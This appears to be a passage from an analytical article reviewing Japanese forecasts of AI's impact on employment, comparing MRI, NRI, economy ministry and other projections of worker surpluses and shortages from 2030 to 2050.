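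Iwamoto complained for several years about the Japanese coverage, mostly of the 47% estimate for the United States. In *IoT/AIが雇用に与える影響と社会政策in第4次産業革命* (2017) ("The effects of the internet of things and AI on employment, and social policy in the fourth industrial revolution"), Iwamoto and Aya Hatano accuse the media of repeating the number and alarming the public while researchers elsewhere moved on. When Iwamoto asked Osborne about the estimate's purpose and assumptions in Tokyo in October 2016, Osborne replied that it showed only what was technically possible and took no account of new jobs. Iwamoto found this answer anticlimactic.

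By 2019 Iwamoto was writing that hardly anyone still took the Frey and Osborne figure seriously, and that Japan was almost the only advanced country whose media kept repeating it. Both claims go too far, since Osborne and Frey had defended the number only a year earlier and the BGR headline shows that foreign outlets simplified in the same way. In *AIが日本の雇用に与える影響の将来予測と政策提言* (2020) ("Forecasts of AI's effect on Japanese employment, and policy proposals"), Iwamoto also blames the alarm for delaying Japan's spending on AI and training. The paper supports this with patent counts, which show that Japan was behind but don't establish the cause.

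Iwamoto's own view was close to MRI's. In the 2019 article, Iwamoto expected total employment to change little and warned of a skills mismatch. The article cites a German government institute that, like MRI, estimated both job losses and gains. The institute projected that Germany would lose 1.46 million jobs and create 1.40 million by 2035.

### How officials used the two figures

The labour ministry cited NRI's 49% estimate and then qualified it. It commissioned a report from an expert group, *IoT･ビッグデータ･AI等が雇用・労働に与える影響に関する研究会報告書* (2017) ("Report of the study group on the effects of the internet of things, big data and AI on employment and labour"), which opens with the estimate as the reason for asking companies what they expected. The group sent a survey to 10,000 firms in early 2017, and 13.8% replied.

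The surveyed firms' answers resembled the task-based view. For each of eight departments, from sales to production, at most 0.6% of firms expected the technology to take over all of an employee's duties. In personnel and general affairs, about 85% expected it to take over some duties or assist with them. Overall, 35% expected their total staffing to fall, 10% expected it to rise and 44% expected no change. However, the firms had little experience on which to base these expectations. Among those that had begun to respond to the new technology in some way, only 4% already used AI.

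Officials also knew of the lower estimates. A labour ministry table compares NRI's result with Arntz and colleagues' 9%, with a note that even 9% may be too high. Ueda and Yamamoto were the two speakers when the subcommittee met in December 2017. According to the ministry's summary, *第３回労働政策基本部会（12月5日開催）ヒアリング概要*, Yamamoto called the Frey and Osborne warning a subjective prediction that ignored the price of new technology and the jobs it might create.

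The same subcommittee heard MRI's projection 14 months later and drew on it in its 2019 report. The projection included new jobs, which addressed one of Yamamoto's objections. For a body that advises on labour policy, it was more useful than the NRI–Oxford estimate of 49%, because it identified which workers might need retraining and what kind of work they might retrain for.

The economy ministry still cited the 49% figure in its 2022 vision for Japan's future workforce, while noting that there was no consensus. By then NRI had reversed its message and was presenting the figure as too little automation rather than too much. Its January 2022 slides, which the labour ministry also published, start from Japan's labour shortage and say that automation can relieve "only" 49% of the workforce. NRI expected demand for white-collar workers, from clerks up to middle managers, to fall sharply, while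 health care would stay short of staff and hard to automate. MRI had projected a similar mismatch, but with most of its surplus of 900,000 production workers in manufacturing, where NRI expected little further effect.

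## How the projection compares with later forecasts and events

MRI has reversed its view of the overall balance twice since 2018. It first projected a surplus of 400,000 workers in 2030. In September 2023, MRI's *スキル可視化で開く日本の労働市場* ("Opening up Japan's labour market by making skills visible") projected a shortage of 1.9 million in 2035. By mid-2026, MRI again expected a surplus, in 2040.

The 2023 shortage did not come from lower expectations of automation.

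| Projected change | 2015 to 2030 (made in 2018) | 2020 to 2035 (made in 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| People available to work | −2.9 million | −2.4 million |
| Jobs removed | −7.3 million | −10.0 million |
| Jobs added | +4.0 million | +9.6 million |
| Overall balance | 0.4 million surplus | 1.9 million shortage |

MRI raised its estimate of the jobs that would disappear but more than doubled its estimate of new ones. It projected that digital technology would save the labour of 9.7 million people, at least 4.6 million of them through generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. It also projected that Japan would need 4.7 million people to carry out the digital changes, 2.7 million for the move to a low-carbon economy, 2.0 million to keep economic activity going and 200,000 to rebuild the semiconductor industry.

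This projected shortage is as sensitive to assumptions as the earlier surplus. The 2.0 million workers needed to maintain economic activity slightly exceed the shortage, so weaker growth alone could eliminate it. MRI also put the mismatch between industries and occupations at 4.8 million. Its headline surpluses in 2018 totaled 2.1 million, though it may have calculated the two figures differently.

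The newest estimate, for 2040, again shows an overall surplus of workers in Japan because it includes labour savings that the 2023 estimate left out. It takes account of robots and of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Yamafuji, a chief researcher at MRI, described the estimate in Recruit's magazine *カレッジマネジメント* (2026) ("College Management") but did not give the number of surplus workers. On the 2023 figures, labour savings a fifth larger would have eliminated the 2035 shortage if nothing else changed.

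MRI seems to have changed its view quickly. In May 2025, its *AIとの共創で切り拓く未来社会* ("A future society opened up by working with AI") still listed a worsening labour shortage among Japan's structural problems and proposed AI as a way to overcome it. Yamafuji now expects the surplus to appear in the big cities, where office and management jobs cluster, and shortages to get worse in rural areas, which have more physical production and service work.

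### The economy ministry's forecasts for 2040

Of the later forecasts, the economy ministry's most resemble MRI's 2018 projection, because they also show a total close to balance but a large mismatch within it. The first was *2040年の産業構造・就業構造の推計* (2025) ("Estimates of the industrial and employment structure in 2040"). The ministry revised it in March 2026 in *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026) ("On the revised estimate of the 2040 employment structure").

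Both versions assume that industrial policy succeeds. Investment grows by 4% a year to reach 200 trillion yen in 2040, and real GDP grows by 1.7% a year. Without active policy, the ministry expects real growth of 0.1%. The number of people in work falls from 67.1 million in 2022 to 63.0 million, while AI, robots and better-trained workers make up for a shortage of about 2 million workers. The surpluses and shortages of the nine regions cancel out to within 10,000 people, so the balanced total is probably a product of the method and not a finding about AI.

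| Workers in 2040 (millions) | Needed / available, 2025 version | Balance | Needed / available, 2026 version | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 11.66 / 13.80 | +2.14 | 10.39 / 14.76 | +4.37 |
| Professional and technical | 13.87 / 13.38 | −0.49 | 18.67 / 16.86 | −1.81 |
| Of these, people to use AI and robots | 4.98 / 1.72 | −3.26 | 7.82 / 4.43 | −3.39 |
| Production | 8.65 / 5.83 | −2.81 | 7.31 / 5.25 | −2.06 |

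The ministry's projected surplus of clerical workers doubled in ten months, but only part of the increase is due to AI. After the ministry reassessed AI's effect on each occupation, its estimate of how many clerical workers employers will need fell by 1.27 million. Its estimate of how many people will be available for clerical work rose by 960,000. The ministry estimated that supply by extending past trends, as MRI did in 2018, which assumes that people will keep moving into clerical work for 18 years even as the number of jobs falls.

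The projected shortage of people to use AI and robots barely changed between the two versions, but it is less reliable than that suggests, because the number needed and the number available both rose by more than 2.7 million. The label is also misleading, because the ministry counts mechanical engineers, information-processing engineers and similar occupations, not everyone who uses AI at work. If these occupations are 3.39 million people short and professionals as a whole are 1.81 million short, all other professionals together have a surplus of about 1.6 million. The ministry's shortage is therefore much narrower than the general shortage of professionals that MRI projected.

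The ministry projects a shortage of production workers, whereas MRI projected a surplus for a broader group. The ministry also expects employers to need fewer production workers, 7.3 million in 2040 compared with 8.4 million employed in 2022, but its supply trend falls much faster, to 5.3 million.

The 2026 revision includes a scenario in which generative AI and robots advance faster. Without generative AI, employers would need 15.3 million clerks in 2040. That number falls to 10.4 million in the main forecast and 6.8 million in the faster scenario. If the supply of clerks stayed at 14.8 million, the surplus in that scenario would be about 8 million, nearly seven times MRI's figure for 2030. The need for workers who carry goods falls from 2.4 million without generative AI to 1.3 million in the faster scenario, while the need for workers in a sample of health-care support occupations falls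 only from 620,000 to 520,000.

The ministry is using the forecast to plan training. It had scheduled meetings of employers, universities and local governments in six regions by the end of May 2026, according to its *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026) ("The revised estimate of the 2040 employment structure and measures in response to the mismatch").

### Why other forecasters expect a general shortage

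Persol and Chuo University expected Japan to be short of clerks too, by 1.67 million in 2030, out of a total shortage of 6.44 million workers. They estimated how many workers each industry would need by dividing its expected output by its productivity, which they assumed would keep rising at the same pace as since 2010. They then split each industry's workers among occupations in the 2017 proportions, so their forecast doesn't allow for AI changing the share of an industry's workers who are clerks.

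In that forecast, automation is only a way to fill the gap of 2.98 million workers that remains after other measures. To check that it could, Persol and Chuo started from Arntz and colleagues' estimate that 7% of Japanese workers had a risk of automation above 70%. They estimated that automation would save 4.9% of all labour, more than the 4.2% needed. The 4.9% is exactly 70% of 7%, so they seem to have left out partial automation of the other 93% of jobs.

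Their next edition, which Chuo University's *Releasing the "Labor Market Future Forecasts 2035"* (2024) summarises, measures the shortage in hours and projects that it will reach 17.75 million hours a day in 2035, equivalent to 3.84 million workers. It projects that more people will be in work than in 2023, but that each will work about 9% fewer hours over the year. Clerical work has the largest shortage of any occupation group, at 3.65 million hours a day, or roughly 790,000 workers at the same conversion rate.

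The Recruit Works Institute's *Future Predictions 2040 in Japan* projects a shortage of 3.41 million workers in 2030 and 11 million in 2040. Its projection of employers' needs uses the occupational mix from the 2020 census through 2040, so AI cannot reduce the share of clerks in this forecast either. It also puts clerks, engineers, teachers and other specialists in a single group, with a projected surplus of 213,000 in 2030. That total could hide a surplus of clerks and a shortage of engineers.

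AI explains only part of the disagreement, because the forecasts also differ on labour supply. Recruit Works expects 57.7 million people to be available for work in 2040, while the economy ministry expects 63.0 million. The gap of 5.3 million is nearly half of Recruit Works' projected shortage. NRI, which produced the 49% estimate, also expects a shortage of about 11 million workers in 2040, according to Matsuoka and Hayakawa's *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計* (2026) ("The labour supply and demand forecasts that human capital management needs").

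In *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* (2026) ("Whose jobs will AI take?"), Takuya Hoshino of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute made a forecast that varies only the assumption about AI, which makes the effect of that assumption easier to see. "Physical AI" here means AI that controls robots and other machines.

| Overall balance compared with 2025 (millions of workers) | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spread of AI | −1.8 | −8.1 | −15.7 |
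| Software AI only | +1.1 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| Software and physical AI | +1.7 | +7.5 | +13.4 |

Without AI, Hoshino projects a large labour shortage, as Recruit Works does. With software AI alone, Hoshino projects an overall surplus by 2030. Hoshino assumes that software AI could eventually replace 25% of labour and physical AI another 15%, and that firms will achieve a fifth of the software replacement by 2030 and all of it by 2050. Hoshino chose these percentages after comparing international studies that measure different things, so they are closer to informed guesses than to estimates. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that AI creates, which pushes the result towards a surplus, whereas MRI's 2023 projection included 4.7 million new jobs from digital technology alone.

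### What has happened since 2015

The number of people in work rose from 65.3 million in 2017 to 67.5 million in 2023, the starting point of Chuo University's later forecast, although MRI had expected the supply of workers to fall by 2.9 million between 2015 and 2030. Employers still wanted more workers after this increase.

Forecasts of a general labor shortage have not done well either. In 2018, Persol and Chuo projected a shortage of 3.84 million workers by 2020 and 5.05 million by 2025. Their 2024 edition implies a shortage of about 2.1 million in 2023. The two editions use different units, but that probably does not explain such a large difference.

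Takeda forecast that the labour market would stay tight until the mid-2020s and then loosen, and the first part was right. In a Bank of Japan survey from December 2025, companies reported labour shortages as severe as the bubble-era record, according to the economy ministry's *地域の産業人材育成について* (2026) ("On training workers for regional industry"). The research firm Teikoku Databank counted 106 bankruptcies caused by labour shortages in 2017 and 427 in 2025, the third record year in a row. The labour market showed no sign of loosening by the end of 2025, but MRI had forecast that loosening would begin only around then.

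The pattern across occupations fits MRI's projection better. Fumihiko Suzuki of the Daiwa Institute of Research reported in *人手不足の構造要因* (2023) ("Structural causes of the labour shortage") that clerical work had more applicants than openings, while professional and manual work were seriously short of people. A quarter of workers in their late 20s were already professionals, but employers still could not find enough of them. The clerical surplus and the professional shortage match MRI's projection. The shortage of manual workers does not match the surplus MRI projected in production, but MRI did not expect that surplus until the second half of the decade.

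Clerical work had a surplus of applicants even though it was not shrinking. The economy ministry's 2026 forecast extends trends from official employment surveys, including those of 2012 and 2022. It projects that the clerical share of the workforce will rise from 22% in 2022 to 23% in 2040 and the professional share from 19% to 27%, so both shares must already have been growing. An occupation can grow and still have a surplus of applicants if the number of people who want to enter it grows faster.

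AI probably had little to do with the clerical surplus of 2023. Suzuki attributes the mismatch partly to rising levels of education, which leave fewer people looking for manual work. Few firms had automated much by then, and even in 2024 only 1.9% of Japanese firms had built AI into their core operations, the lowest share in the G7, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research's *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？* (2026) ("How will the use of AI change Japan's economy?"). MRI had expected specialised AI to start reducing office work in the early 2020s, so it may have predicted the surplus correctly but for the wrong reason.

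Looser definitions give higher figures for AI use. Keisuke Kobayashi of MURC reports in *生成AIは人手不足の打開策となるか* ("Can generative AI solve the labour shortage?", 2026) that about 40% of information and communications firms and 20% of retailers had adopted generative AI in 2025. Adoption was low in construction and transport, where labour shortages were worst.

A large projected surplus of clerks also does not necessarily mean that many will be unemployed. The Daiwa Institute modelled the effects of AI on unemployment and pay up to 2034. In its fastest scenario, unemployment in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, nearly all of them clerical, rises by only about 30,000 people over ten years. The effect on pay is much larger. Workers in those occupations earned 10% more in 2024 than workers in occupations that AI was unlikely to replace, but in this scenario they earn 10% less by 2034.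 Wages can adjust in the model, unlike in MRI's 2018 calculation, but workers cannot move between groups of occupations.

### Is non-routine thinking work still the safest?

In 2018, MRI advised a move towards non-routine work and expected demand for the cognitive kind, such as planning and design, to grow. Its researchers' findings are now more mixed. Yamafuji compares two jobs that both involve technical knowledge and judgement. Generative AI can do nine of a computer systems analyst's 23 tasks, and those nine take up 50% of the analyst's working time. It can do two of an IT project manager's 22 tasks, and those two take up 6%. Yamafuji attributes the difference to the amount of communication and negotiation in the manager's job, and adds that the IT industry is already starting to find that it does not need programmers. The method behind the percentages dates from 2023, before companies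 began to use AI agents widely, so both percentages are probably too low for 2026.

Hoshino ranks occupations by how easily software AI could replace them, with natural scientists first and accountants second. Lawyers and judges are 11th, systems designers 12th, programmers 18th and doctors 19th. General clerks are only 20th. The score counts creative judgement as a protection against AI, much as MRI's map did, but natural scientists still come first, presumably because so much of their work involves text and data.

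The details of the ranking are hard to trust. Airline pilots are 16th, the clergy 26th and fish farmers 28th, all above accounting clerks. Clerical jobs still make up about half of Hoshino's projected surplus in 2050, because there are so many clerks. But Hoshino also projects a combined surplus of 720,000 systems designers, programmers and other information engineers, occupations in which MRI expected a shortage.

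The Daiwa Institute's list of occupations exposed to generative AI supports MRI's original view. The list covers 22% of Japanese workers and includes tax accountants and some teachers, but no engineers or scientists. However, the institute drew up the list in 2024 and dates the spread of AI agents to 2025, so the list is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

Hoshino and the economy ministry disagree about some occupations. The ministry projects a shortage of 3.4 million people to use AI and robots, in occupations such as mechanical engineering and information-processing engineering. Hoshino ranks both among the 21 most replaceable, while the ministry expects faster progress in AI to increase the need for these workers. That could happen if cheaper software leads companies to order much more of it, or if factories need many engineers to install robots. If AI agents do most of that work,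 Japan could train millions of people for jobs in which they are no longer needed. Neither forecast includes a model of how much more engineering work companies would want if AI made it cheaper.

Work that depends on physical contact with people looks safer than either kind of office work. Hoshino projects a shortage of 610,000 care workers in 2050, and adding robots to the forecast does not reduce it. This is partly due to the assumption that robots cannot take over personal care, but Hoshino expects people to become more willing to accept machines if the alternative is no care.
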